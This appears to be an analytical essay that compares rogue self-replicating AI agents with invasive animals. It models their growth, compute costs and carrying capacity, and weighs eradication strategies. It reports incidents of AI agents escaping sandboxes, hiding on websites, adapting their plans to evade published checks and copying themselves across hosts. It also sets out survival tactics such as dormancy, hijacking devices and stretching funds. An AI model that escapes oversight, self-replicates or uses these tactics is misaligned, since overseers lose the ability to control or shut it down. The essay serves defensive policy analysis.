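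Once researchers knew what to look for, it took them about a week to identify at least 12 more websites the agents had used (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*). These included a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher and a public page of visitor statistics at Vanderbilt University, which had logged the agents' visits. Some of the activity came before the period the first report covered, and some came after.

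This fits METR's view that agents don't hide their tracks well enough to withstand investigation. It also shows that an investigation can start late, since more than two months passed between the moderator's first deletions and the researchers' report. As far as anyone knows, the wiki agents weren't multiplying. But a population that doubled every day and a half, like the worm in Guan and colleagues' test, would grow from one copy to a thousand in about two weeks.

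Every recorded case involves agents that failed to hide or hardly tried, since any that stayed hidden would not be on record. The known cases therefore probably make agents look worse at hiding than they are, just as a trapper's catch makes possums look bolder than they are. Nobody can say how large this error is without knowing the detection rate.

Tests like METR's partly avoid this problem because the testers know what the agent is doing and can count the times monitoring misses it. Nafus and colleagues could also count their misses, because the pythons carried transmitters. Without the transmitters, the researchers would have known about the six pythons they found but not about the days when they walked past one.

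## What takes the place of food and territory?

If nobody hunts the pigs on a small island, their numbers still stop rising at some point, because only so much food grows there. Agents need compute somewhat as pigs need food. Copying an agent's files takes few resources, but a running copy uses processors at every step, and somebody has to own, power and pay for those processors. It is harder to say how many agents the available compute could support.

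### The logistic rule

The growth rule, dN/dt = (b − d)N, has no upper limit while b and d stay constant. The simplest correction lets crowding change them. Suppose each extra animal lowers the additions per head by a small amount, u, and raises the losses per head by another, v, because there is a little less food for everyone:

dN/dt = [(b − uN) − (d + vN)]N

Now write r for b − d, the growth rate without crowding, and K for r/(u + v). This gives the logistic rule:

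dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity. On an imaginary island where r is 0.5 a year and K is 400 pigs, a herd of 40 adds 18 pigs a year. A herd of 200 adds 50, the maximum, and a herd of 380 adds fewer than ten. If a farmer brings in enough pigs to raise the herd to 500, it at first shrinks by about 62 a year.

The limit has little effect on a population far below it. If agents start from one copy and double every day and a half, as Guan and colleagues' worm did on its test network, there are about 100 copies after ten days whether K is 100,000 or 10,000. After thirty days there are about 91,000 with the higher K and 9,900 with the lower. Scarce compute would limit the final number of agents, but it would give defenders more time at the start only if it also slowed each copy.

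Agents can get compute by hijacking machines, by using stolen accounts whose owners get the bill, or by renting. Renting takes both money and an account that a provider will accept, so the scarcer of the two sets the limit. In running copies:

K = H/h + S + min(M/c, A)

H is the number of machines agents could hijack, and h is the number they need for one copy. S is the number of copies that stolen accounts would allow. M is the money agents can take in each day, c is the daily cost of one copy, and A is the number of copies providers would allow on the agents' own accounts.

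An island's carrying capacity, K, usually changes slowly, but K for rogue agents can change within hours. A model that is cheaper to run lowers c, and one software update can remove a million machines from H.

### Seeds and running copies

Carrying capacity (K) limits the number of running copies but not the number of stored files. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model fit on a cheap memory card and can stay there for years without using power. Similarly, a field's soil can hold far more dormant seeds than the field could support as plants.

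Unlike a seed, which starts growing when the soil is warm and wet enough, a weights file runs only when a person or a program starts it. An agent that expected to lose its compute could leave behind a small ordinary program that checks from time to time whether a machine is free. This program would use almost no computing resources, and searchers could look for it as they look for any other malware.

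A running agent can also come close to dormancy by slowing down if it pays for each step, because it spends nothing between steps. Such an agent is closer to a large python, which can go for months between meals, than to a pig, which soon weakens if it stops eating. An agent that rents a processor by the hour pays even when it does nothing.

### What a copy has to earn

Providers of AI models charge by the token, a fragment of a word. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, cost $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Text that the provider had already processed at an earlier step cost $0.26 per million tokens.

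Suppose that at each step an agent reads 50,000 tokens, 45,000 of them repeated from the step before, and writes 1,000. The repeated text costs about 1.2 cents, the new text 0.7 cents and the writing 0.4 cents, for a total of 2.3 cents. At one step a minute, that comes to about $33 a day, or $1,000 a month, and a copy that earns less than this runs out of money.

The agent can pay for a second copy only if it earns more than its own costs. It needs to save $1,000 to start the new copy with a month's running costs in hand.

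| Earnings per day | Left after costs | Time to save for another copy |
|---|---|---|
| $33 | Nothing | Never |
| $40 | $7 | About five months |
| $66 | $33 | A month |
| $330 | $297 | Three and a half days |

If every copy does the same, the time in the last column is also the population's doubling time. For the population to double every day and a half, each copy would have to earn about $700 a day. An agent could multiply faster by giving each new copy less funding, but then more of them would run out of money before earning anything. Plants have a similar trade-off between making a few large seeds and many small ones.

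An agent can make its money last much longer by acting less often. A copy with $5 left can afford about 216 steps, which last less than four hours at one a minute. If it takes only one step a day, the provider will probably have discarded the earlier text, so the agent pays full price to read it again and each step costs about 7 cents. Even so, the $5 lasts more than two months. An agent that acts once a day is unlikely to earn much, but it can wait for an opportunity.

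If the agent instead rents a processor to run its own model, it pays the same rent however little it does. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is $72 a day. A single copy has to earn all of it, but if thirty copies can share the processor, each needs only $2.40 a day. Small groups therefore do worse per copy, an Allee effect that comes from splitting the rent rather than from finding mates or breaking in together. Sharing also lets the provider stop all thirty copies by closing one account.

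The essay *personality self replicators* describes agents that run on a company's servers and could spread by copying only the files that hold their character and memory. The number of suitable machines hardly matters for these agents, and their carrying capacity, K, depends on money and accounts.

Money also runs short as the number of agents rises. If all the scams and odd jobs open to a group of agents bring in $10,000 a day, they can pay for about 300 copies at $33 a day each, and further copies only divide the same income. In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a cooperating group had to reach about 463 agents before it would grow. If such a group could pay for only 300, it couldn't grow at any size.

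### Whether agents can earn it

There is little evidence that agents can honestly earn enough to keep running. The 173 dormant agents on iLands had run out of funds. Anthropic let a Claude-based agent called Claudius run the vending machines in its offices, finding suppliers and agreeing prices with staff by chat. People reviewed its purchases, helped when it got stuck and did the physical work. It still lost "quite a bit of money", Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told CBS News in *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. One employee got $200 out of it by pretending that it had promised a discount. The team then added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to agree prices with Claudius.

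Claudius ran on an older model, and its customers enjoyed tricking it, so it may be a poor guide to what agents could earn in late 2026. It is also a poor guide to theft and fraud, where the agent would be the one deceiving people.

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, covers more of what an escaped agent would need. It tests whether an agent can obtain weights, compute and money, and whether it can keep its access to the compute. The institute tested seven leading models on 20 kinds of task. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of them, and on the hardest versions of 9.

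Allowing ten tries is a lenient standard, because an agent that succeeds once in fourteen attempts meets it. Ten tries may be realistic for opening an account, where failure has few consequences, but is less realistic for stealing weights, where one failed attempt can alert the owner.

The models did well at navigating compute providers' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card that would fool a simple version of the checks banks make on new customers. Some models tried to draw the card from scratch with basic drawing software.

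In the formula for K, this failure keeps A low. An agent could have plenty of money and still find no provider that will accept it as a customer. The institute concluded that agents would have trouble using the ordinary financial system without human help. Some people might help, as Malagasy farmers help the marbled crayfish, if they got a share of the profits. The institute also expected the barrier to weaken, because image generators had improved since its tests.

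RepliBench may also understate what the models could do. Some did nothing on a task and then claimed to have finished it, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

By December 2025, models' success rate on the institute's replication tests had passed 60%. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new compute. Newer models are probably better at this, though how much better is unclear. This difficulty matters for METR's 2024 judgement that hidden clusters of agents would be impractical to shut down, because agents have to obtain compute before they can hide on it.

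### Fifteen television boxes

An agent that can't earn money or pass an identity check can still hijack machines. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, looked at the cheapest ones, household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests of separate parts of the process.

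The speed test used the fifteen television boxes, costing about $55 each, that shared Gemma 4 26B. A language model computes in a series of layers, and each box held two, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) explains. Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, took around 43 minutes.

In another test, a small model tried to get the necessary software running on nine kinds of unfamiliar machine and succeeded on eight. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* names the model as Qwen3.5-9B and lists some of the machines, which ranged from Apple computers and small Nvidia boards to data-centre processors. The range of hardware an agent can use is like the range of food an animal can eat. A koala lives almost entirely on eucalyptus leaves,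 whereas a pig eats nearly anything, and an agent that can set itself up on many kinds of device has a larger H.

For the copying test, Zhou and Freeman simulated eight Android devices on Google's cloud. Each had an open maintenance connection that required no password, so breaking in took no skill. GLM-5.2 spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other.

But GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, which is far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device. No other open-weight model in the test finished the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, even though the smaller models could ask a larger one for help.

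According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Zhou and Freeman describe a floor, which is the ability a model needs to complete the whole process, and a ceiling, which is the ability of the largest model that the devices can run. They say the ceiling is still below the floor. In the growth rule, a model below the floor has a b of about zero on these devices, however many of them there are. GLM-5.2 is above the floor, but it would need more than 250 of the larger boxes just to hold its weights.

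Palisade's results in May are consistent with this. Qwen3.6-27B, a model of about the right size, copied itself in those tests, but onto machines with a data-centre processor.

### What two million boxes would support

Zhou and Freeman's estimate is one of the few attempts to calculate K, the carrying capacity. They based the supply of devices on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. At fifteen devices per copy, a botnet that size could support about 133,000 running copies of Gemma 4 26B, according to Tom's Hardware.

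The 133,000 copies would be extremely slow. Zhou and Freeman put the fleet's total computing power at roughly 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors, which are no longer its newest. Together, the copies would write about as many tokens as 3,100 agents each writing 1,000 a minute. Ecologists also find counts misleading when they compare a field of mice with a field of cattle, so they often compare total weight instead.

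A group of fifteen boxes writes about 34,000 tokens a day, which would sell for 15 cents at GLM-5.2's price, so each hijacked box is worth about a cent a day. A stolen access key for a paid AI service, with a spending limit of $100 a day, would buy as much writing as 10,000 boxes produce, and from a more capable model. Agents that could earn even a little money honestly or steal a few keys would have little reason to hijack television boxes. The boxes are attractive because nobody checks the user's identity and the owners pay for the electricity.

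Growth would also be slow. Based on how much a model has to read and write to set up a new machine, Zhou and Freeman estimate that setup would take Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours at television-box speed, and Gemma 71 to 150 hours. Overall, they estimate a doubling time of days.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years of work even at the fastest speed, and treats this as a reason not to worry much. But that figure is the total work, which a growing population divides among more and more copies. One group of fifteen devices would have to double about 17 times to reach 133,000 groups, or two million devices.

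How long 17 doublings take depends on how often a group running Gemma has to work out the set-up. If it has to do so only once for each new group, and can then repeat the set-up on identical boxes with an ordinary script, it doubles every three to six days and would fill the whole supply in about seven to fifteen weeks if nothing failed. If it has to start from scratch on every box, each doubling takes between six weeks and three months, and filling the supply takes two to four and a half years. In practice, failures and repairs would lengthen both times, and owners would replace some of the boxes in the meantime. The agents would also compete with criminals, who already want the same devices for botnets like Kimwolf.

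A copy spread over fifteen machines also generates network traffic, because the weights have to reach the machines and the machines then exchange data at every step. Tom's Hardware expects this traffic to make the activity very easy to detect.

Better hardware would change the estimate more than additional boxes would. If data-centre servers hold eight processors each, as many do, five servers would match all two million boxes. Zhou and Freeman suggest that later replicators might go after such processors. However, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* in The Korea Times notes that the experiments did not demonstrate copying through commercial data centres. Data-centre servers are also the machines that owners watch most closely. An escaped pig faces a similar obstacle, since it can find scraps behind any house in a village but has to get into a locked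 grain store to live well.

### Objections to the study

Michael Bailey, a worm and botnet specialist at Georgia Tech, expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts they will look like Anthropic's version. He told Engadget that a real AI botnet would probably work more like a dropper, which gets onto a device and then installs other code. Most of the hijacked machines would hold a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, and only some would run a model.

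Carrying capacity would limit the agents less in Bailey's version. Two million boxes that each run a small program need far less memory and traffic than the same number holding pieces of a model, and the few copies of the model could run on faster machines. The number of devices in the botnet would then be a poor guide to the number of agents.

Bailey is also unimpressed by the claim that AI would make botnets adaptable. Mirai, a botnet that knocked large parts of the internet offline in 2016, already ran on routers and cameras with different chips, although people had to do some work for each new type. An AI model could do that work. Bailey accepts that this would be new, but does not think Anthropic demonstrated it convincingly, because its test network was trivial to break into. He expects AI to change the balance of costs between attackers and defenders without creating a new kind of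 attack.

Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He did not think running a small model on cheap televisions amounted to a security crisis.

Martin is right about the present, and Zhou and Freeman largely agree. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," they write, as quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* The charge of exaggeration fits better when the study is compared with the warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm could soon take over the internet. Forty processors' worth of compute is a very small base for that. Agents would have to get into data centres or steal large numbers of accounts, and the television boxes provide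 no evidence about whether they could do either.

Other specialists took the study more seriously. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told reporters that a worm that could improvise ways into devices without relying on a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Centre for Security and Emerging Technology thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after the summer's incidents, but warned against treating it as a prediction.

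### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and small replicators may be possible soon after. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that this was a little earlier than he would have guessed, and that he would have started to worry seriously in the summer of 2027.

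The end of November 2026 was too early to judge the forecast. The forecast is about what small models could do in a test, and a small model could pass that test without anyone releasing it. The lack of any confirmed self-sustaining population by then therefore doesn't count against the forecast. A fair check would repeat the eight-device experiment with the best new small models, leaving out GLM-5.2.

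The reasoning behind the date has a weak step. Zhou and Freeman measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many kinds of test into one number. A small model that matches GLM-5.2's score might still be worse at a long chain of set-up tasks, where one mistake can spoil the rest. Zhou and Freeman report that small models can already do many of the steps and go wrong mainly when combining them.

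Even if the forecast comes true on time, it concerns only the floor. A more capable model of the same size would make fewer mistakes and might need fewer tokens to set up the next group, but it would still take about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens on the same fifteen boxes.

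## Which ways of containing animals carry over?

People would have time to remove agents as slow as the ones on those television boxes. Experience with escaped animals suggests that removal works if it is faster than breeding and no animals get back in. Pest controllers have tried to eradicate vertebrates from islands at least 1,300 times, according to PestSmart's *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020).

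Planners still use a checklist that two Australian government scientists published in 1995. Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, define eradication as the complete and permanent removal of a pest from a defined area by a campaign with an end date. They set six conditions:

1. Removal is faster than increase at every population density.
2. No animals enter from outside.
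3. Every animal that can breed is at risk.
4. Searchers can detect the animals when only a few are left.
5. The benefits exceed the costs, with distant benefits counting for less.
6. Society supports the effort.

If any of the first three fails, the campaign fails too. The other three help decide whether eradication is better than continuing control, which means killing a share of the population every year.

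### Twelve years on Raoul Island

Feral goats once lived on Raoul, a remote New Zealand island of 2,943 hectares. Hunters removed them all in 12 years of annual culls. No new goats could walk onto the island, and the hunters could eventually reach every goat on it. Finding and removing the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days, and the last five cost $10,000 each to remove.

The slow pace made the job harder. Goats that survived one cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs before the next. As plants grew back, the remaining goats had more food and doubled their birth rate. Hunters then had to remove twice as large a share of the herd each year to keep it shrinking.

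Nobody knows of an escaped population of AI agents, but the checklist can show in advance where eradicating one would be difficult.

### Removing agents faster than they multiply

Bomford and O'Brien put population growth after a cull at 75% a year for feral goats and 86% for feral pigs. To hold numbers level, hunters have to remove 43% of the goats or 46% of the pigs each year. Agents that double in number every day and a half, as Guan and colleagues' worm did on its test network, grow by 59% a day, so defenders would have to remove 37% of them every day. Unless there were very few agents, people couldn't do that by hand for long and would need programs that find and stop copies automatically.

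Removal must also outpace breeding when few animals are left. Shooting feral buffalo from a helicopter costs far more per animal where buffalo are scarce, because the helicopter has to cover the same ground for fewer kills. A cloud provider searching all its accounts for a known sign of rogue agents also does the same work whether it finds five or five thousand, but it can repeat the search every hour for very little money. That advantage disappears when the agents are on machines that belong to thousands of different people.

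Removing some agents can help the rest, as removing some animals did on Raoul. In the earlier example, scams and odd jobs bring in $10,000 a day, which about 300 copies share, so each just covers its costs of $33 a day. If defenders remove half of them, the others earn about $67 a day each, enough to fund another copy within a month. Agents that run on hijacked machines would not benefit this way while machines were plentiful.

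How far a pest travels may matter more than how fast it breeds. Campaigns in Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, which breed quickly but don't spread far. A campaign against mink, which breed much more slowly, failed, and Bomford and O'Brien cite an ecologist who blames how far mink travel. Agents can both multiply quickly and spread far, as Palisade's test agents did when they copied themselves across four countries in under three hours.

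### When new agents keep arriving

Suppose that defenders are winning and the number of escaped agents halves every week, but ten new ones escape each week. If there are N agents this week, there will be 0.5N + 10 next week. The number stops changing when N = 0.5N + 10, so:

N = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20

A population of 500 falls to 260, 140, 80 and then 50 in the first four weeks. After nine weeks it is within one agent of 20 and stays there. An area that starts with no agents fills up towards the same number.

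Cadotte (2026) gives the general formula in *Evolutionary AI Control*. If F agents arrive each week and a share s of the population, counting any new copies, carries over from one week to the next, the population settles at F/(1 − s) as long as s is below 1.

| Share that carries over each week | New escapes per week | Number in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 11 |
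| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Removing escaped agents faster helps a great deal at first and then hardly at all. If ten agents escape every week, defenders who clear them all each week will still find ten more the next week, and only preventing escapes lowers that number.

The number of weekly escapes may also grow. Cadotte shows that an escaped population can grow without limit, even if each escaped agent leaves less than one successor on average, as long as the lawful population that supplies it keeps growing. Suppose the ten weekly escapes rise by 5% a week because companies are running more agents. After a year there would be about 126 escapes a week and about 230 agents at large, even with defenders still halving the existing ones every week.

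These figures are averages. If an average of ten agents escape each week, they don't copy themselves, and each independently has a 50% chance of surviving the week, the chance that no agents are at large in a given week is e^(−20), or about one in 500 million. But if one agent escapes every ten weeks on average, about 82% of weeks have none at large. Californian officials were in something like this second position with the oriental fruit fly, which they had "eradicated" 15 times by 1986. Each campaign may have been worthwhile, but none kept the fly out permanently.

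Developers can do a lot about escapes from their own tests, since they can stop the tests. They can do much less about published weights, which let anyone start a new agent years after defenders have removed the last one. Some people will do so by accident and others on purpose. Similarly, recreational hunters are thought to have undermined goat control in Australia by releasing goats to shoot, and Bomford and O'Brien think nobody can eradicate feral cats where people keep cats as pets.

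People eradicated smallpox, but samples of the virus still exist. Officially, only two laboratories hold them, and both guard them closely. Nobody can guard a weights file that way when thousands of people have copies. Every new open-weight model that can copy itself adds another possible source of rogue agents.

The realistic aim is probably lasting suppression of rogue agents, at least worldwide, but a company or cloud provider might still clear its own network and then keep new ones out. Wardens tried this with foxes in Yathong Nature Reserve, an area of 20,400 hectares in New South Wales. Clearing the reserve with poison baits cost $18,000, and baiting around it to keep new foxes out cost about $16,000 a year. Some foxes still got in, and without the yearly baiting they would come back.

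### Reaching the last ones

Removing the possums from Kapiti Island in New Zealand took more than one method. Trappers and poisoners reduced their numbers, and hunters with trained dogs then found the ones that remained. Stopping rogue agents would also take a combination of methods, because closing accounts only works on agents that rent machines, and the hijacked machines that other agents run on would need cleaning. Some of the machines will belong to people who never respond when contacted, or be in countries whose authorities won't cooperate.

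Alternating between methods can be worse than using only one. Cadotte gives a mathematical example of two sets of rules that would each wipe out a population if kept in force, but that make it double every generation when they alternate. Similarly, defenders might close accounts in odd weeks, after each agent using one has set up two copies on hijacked machines, and clean machines in even weeks, after each agent there has set up copies on two new accounts. If defenders kept to one method, and agents in the other place disappeared without leaving copies, the population would be gone in two weeks. Switching every week would instead turn 100 agents into 200, then 400, then 800. The example is contrived, but it gives a reason to cover every refuge at once.

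Detecting the last few agents is harder than detecting the last few goats, because an agent that knows how the searchers work can evade them, so finding nothing may not show that none are left. Bomford and O'Brien require only a rough index of numbers, not a full count, provided the index still changes when numbers are close to zero. The number of reported break-ins probably wouldn't, since a handful of agents that act once a day may cause none.

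### Costs and consent

Bomford and O'Brien illustrate the fifth condition with a campaign that costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years and brings benefits of $8 per hectare a year forever. Without discounting, twenty years of benefits would repay the total cost of $160. But money now is usually worth more than money later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the cost is worth about $98 today and the benefits no more than $80, even if they start at once.

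Discounting matters less for a population that could keep growing or do catastrophic damage, because the harm from leaving it alone also grows. Re-entry matters more, because the case for spending a lot now is that it ends the expense for good. That can't be guaranteed once an agent's weights are published, since the agent could be started again from them.

Campaigns can also hurt bystanders. In Britain, trappers caught seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters and thousands of water voles. The imaginary test for rogue agents described earlier would flag about eleven lawful agents for each rogue one. Investigating a lawful agent does less harm than killing an otter, but if providers shut down every agent they flagged, businesses that depend on agents would soon want the campaign to stop.

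An effective method can still lose public support. The US Navy shot feral goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, until a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The court restricted the Navy to non-lethal methods, which didn't work. Some people may object to deleting agents they have come to like, but ownership is probably the bigger obstacle. Pest controllers need a legal right to enter private land, and defenders would need a similar right to remove software from a stranger's television box, perhaps in another country.

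### What each measure becomes

Quarantine keeps a newly arrived animal apart until it has had time to show signs of disease. The counterpart for agents is testing in a sandbox before release, but in July the agents got out of their sandbox. Observation also reveals less about an agent than about a sick dog, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Rana and Singh propose conditions that developers of high-impact agents should have to meet before release. For instance, agents must not be able to buy cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers must test that they can shut the agents down. Developers of an open-weight model have to do all this before publishing it, because nobody can return it to quarantine afterwards.

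Early detection and rapid response matter more for agents than for most animals. The sooner a containment campaign starts, the smaller the area it has to cover. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected its agents' unusual activity in the July incident three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. If the number of agents doubled every day and a half, it would have quadrupled in that time.

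Outsiders may be quicker to find rogue agents. Volunteers who call themselves Swarmchasers found the agents on Tencent's cloud, according to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*. They contacted the agents, invited a New York Times reporter to question them, and expect to find more such fleets. But volunteers can't switch an agent off, and a rapid response depends on knowing whom to call. Here, Tencent ran the evaluation and could deal with the agents, but there may be nobody to call about an agent running on hijacked machines in ten countries.

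Sterilisation carries over only in part. Developers can remove an agent's ability to reproduce before it gets out by denying it permission to start other agents, rent machines or read its own weights. This works while the developer holds the weights, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can give it any permissions they like. The most effective form of sterilisation, releasing sterile male insects whose mates then leave no young, doesn't carry over because agents don't mate. Like a neutered cat that still catches birds, an agent that can't reproduce can still do damage until somebody stops it.

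*Python Hunting*, a 2025 law article by Stone and Stone, compares sterilisation with kill switches. Stone and Stone start from Florida's Burmese pythons and ask how the law should deal with AI-driven robots whose owners abandon them. They discuss only physical machines, not agents that spread as software, but some of their proposals would suit both. They want owners of risky robots to show that they are still in control, perhaps daily or even continuously, by giving an instruction that the robot must carry out in time. An agent's permissions could similarly expire unless its owner renewed them. This would raise d in the growth rule without anyone having to find the agent, but it would do nothing about an agent running on stolen machines with its own copy of the weights.

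Taking away food and shelter may be the measure that carries over best. Vaccinators eradicated rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle, by leaving it too few animals to infect, so they didn't have to find every particle. PestSmart calls this worldwide eradication probably the most remarkable success of its kind. Patching a flaw similarly protects a machine from agents that would have used it, even if nobody has found them. This lowers one term in the formula for carrying capacity, the number of machines agents can hijack. Closing stolen accounts removes another source of compute, and checking who buys compute limits how much agents can rent, but none of these measures is enough alone.

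Patching has to be quick, and AI is making flaws easier to find. In November, American agencies told organisations to patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, or take the affected systems offline. OpenAI credited the security firm Calif with finding one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but many cheap household devices never get updates, so their owners would have to unplug them.

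Bounties are the most doubtful of these measures. Florida pays hunters to bring in pythons. Stone and Stone suggest that anyone who licenses a risky robot should pay a fee based on how hard it would be to find and catch if it were abandoned. The money would stay in escrow for whoever captured the robot, and the last owner would get some or all of it back after disposing of the robot properly. They want a tag on every robot so that hunters could tell which ones they were allowed to capture. This would at least put the cost on the people who create the risk, whereas the python owners paid into no such fund.

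A bounty per captured agent would invite fraud, because copying an agent costs almost nothing. A hunter could make a thousand copies and collect a reward for each. Paying for each group of agents or each way in that a hunter reported would be safer, much as software companies already pay people who report flaws. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each agent's prompts, memory and tools, a little like a breeder's pedigree. Tagging of this kind would help with lawful agents, but a rogue agent has no reason to keep its tag.

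### Does imperfect control breed resistance?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect control on AI reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help AI escape it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they compare this with pests and bacteria that rapidly evolve resistance to pesticides and antibiotics. When a farmer poisons rats with warfarin, for example, those with genes that protect them from it survive and breed.

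Incomplete removal of the goats on Raoul had measured drawbacks that did not depend on evolution. The survivors' birth rate doubled because they had more food, and they became harder to hunt because they had learned to avoid hunters. Both effects could occur among agents with identical weights, since the survivors may have more money to share and may keep notes on how defenders caught the others.

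Agents can evolve resistance to capture only if they differ in ways that their copies inherit. Suppose defenders catch 90% of agents in each round and the survivors then double. If all 1,000 agents are exact copies, the survivors were lucky, and the next round should catch about 90% again. But if ten of them carry an instruction that lets them avoid capture nine times out of ten, and their copies inherit it, those agents will make up a growing share of the population.

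| | All copies the same | Ten of the 1,000 hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After round 1 | 200 | 216 |
| After round 2 | 40 | 72 |
| After round 3 | 8 | 66 |
| After round 4 | 2 | 107 |
| After round 5 | Fewer than one | 189 |

The campaign seems to be working for three rounds, after which nearly all the agents left are of the kind that defenders can't catch.

Exact copies therefore avoid this problem only if everything that affects their survival is identical, including their notes, their instructions and where they run, as well as their weights. If defenders clean up one country's machines and leave another's alone, the survivors will all be in the second country, and their copies may well start out there too. The escaped agents may also run on several different models, so removing the clumsy ones leaves more compute for the rest. An agent can also tell the others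 how it avoided capture, whereas a resistant rat can pass its resistance only to its young.

Complete control over AI agents' reproduction, which Müller and colleagues recommend, is already impossible because some models' weights have been published. Cadotte recommends more narrowly that controls cover every way an agent can leave successors, including copying, moving to another host and passing on its memory, because blocking one of these favours agents that use another.

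Removing animals quickly, in a single round, also helps, because they have had no earlier chance to learn to avoid the method or be selected for resistance to it. According to Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, some species need only one method applied once, such as poison bait dropped from the air for rodents. Defenders could do the equivalent with agents by watching quietly until they had found as many of the agents' accounts and machines as they could, then shutting them all down within the same hour. The agents would multiply while defenders watched, so this only makes sense if the agents are growing slowly in number.

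Defenders could also reserve one method for agents that survive the others, as the hunters on Kapiti used dogs on possums that the traps had missed. Agents can't have learned from experience to avoid a method that nobody has used, but they may be able to read about it. The July agents changed their plans because of a check described in a published paper, so defenders would have to keep the reserve method unpublished.

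## Would an established population of rogue agents decline?

People who can't get rid of a pest sometimes hope that it will decline on its own. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues) cites a Dutch survey in which an overwhelming majority believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion. The equivalent hope for rogue agents is that a population that survives its risky early days will later shrink without much effort from defenders. Nobody has observed such a population, so the evidence has to come from animals, computer worms and botnets.

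### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 young reindeer, 24 of them female, on St Matthew, an island of 332 square kilometres in the Bering Sea. The herd grew to about 1,350 by the summer of 1957 and 6,000 by the summer of 1963, doubling about every two and a half years. When the biologist David Klein returned in 1966, he found 42 reindeer and a great many skeletons. Only one of the 42 was male, and it probably couldn't breed. The herd died out over the next decade or so, according to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska.

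The usual explanation is that the herd exhausted its food supply. Under the logistic rule, numbers level off as they approach the carrying capacity, but a herd can overshoot if it lives for years on a stock of slow-growing lichen. Klein had seen trampled and overgrazed lichen, and in 1963 he noted that the animals were smaller and there were fewer yearlings. He concluded that food and climate together had limited the herd.

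Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, blame the weather for the crash. Klein had reported that calves per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but they traced the 75 to a small sample that he had rejected as biased. The better figure for 1957 was also 60. Of the animals that died, 72% were between one and three years old, as in a herd still growing fast. They argue that a food shortage would have caused a decline over several years, but the evidence suggests that the whole die-off happened in the winter of 1963–64. Other island herds, some of them sparse, have crashed in a single winter when snow or ice covered their food.

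Their argument from timing is strong, but the nearest long weather records come from islands about 400 km away. They accept that heavy grazing would probably have affected the herd soon. Hunger is a clearer cause of the wolves' decline on Coronation Island, also in Alaska. Two pairs of wolves arrived there in 1960. By 1964 there were 13, and they had greatly reduced the deer they ate. By 1968 one wolf was left, as Klein reports in *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska*.

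Predators and disease can also catch up with an invader that left its old enemies behind, but that doesn't always reduce its numbers. In the Hudson River, the share of zebra mussels dying each year rose from 46% to more than 99% over the first twenty years of the invasion, partly because blue crabs ate more of them. According to Strayer and colleagues, the number of mussels didn't change, because enough young ones settled to replace the dead.

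### How often invaders collapse

Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, found that populations of established invasive species do collapse on their own, but that researchers had rarely studied the causes with experiments or measurements. Two widespread species, the giant African snail and Canadian pondweed, seemed to expand rapidly and then decline rapidly. Disease may be the immediate cause of the snail's decline, but nobody has explained the pondweed's repeated collapses.

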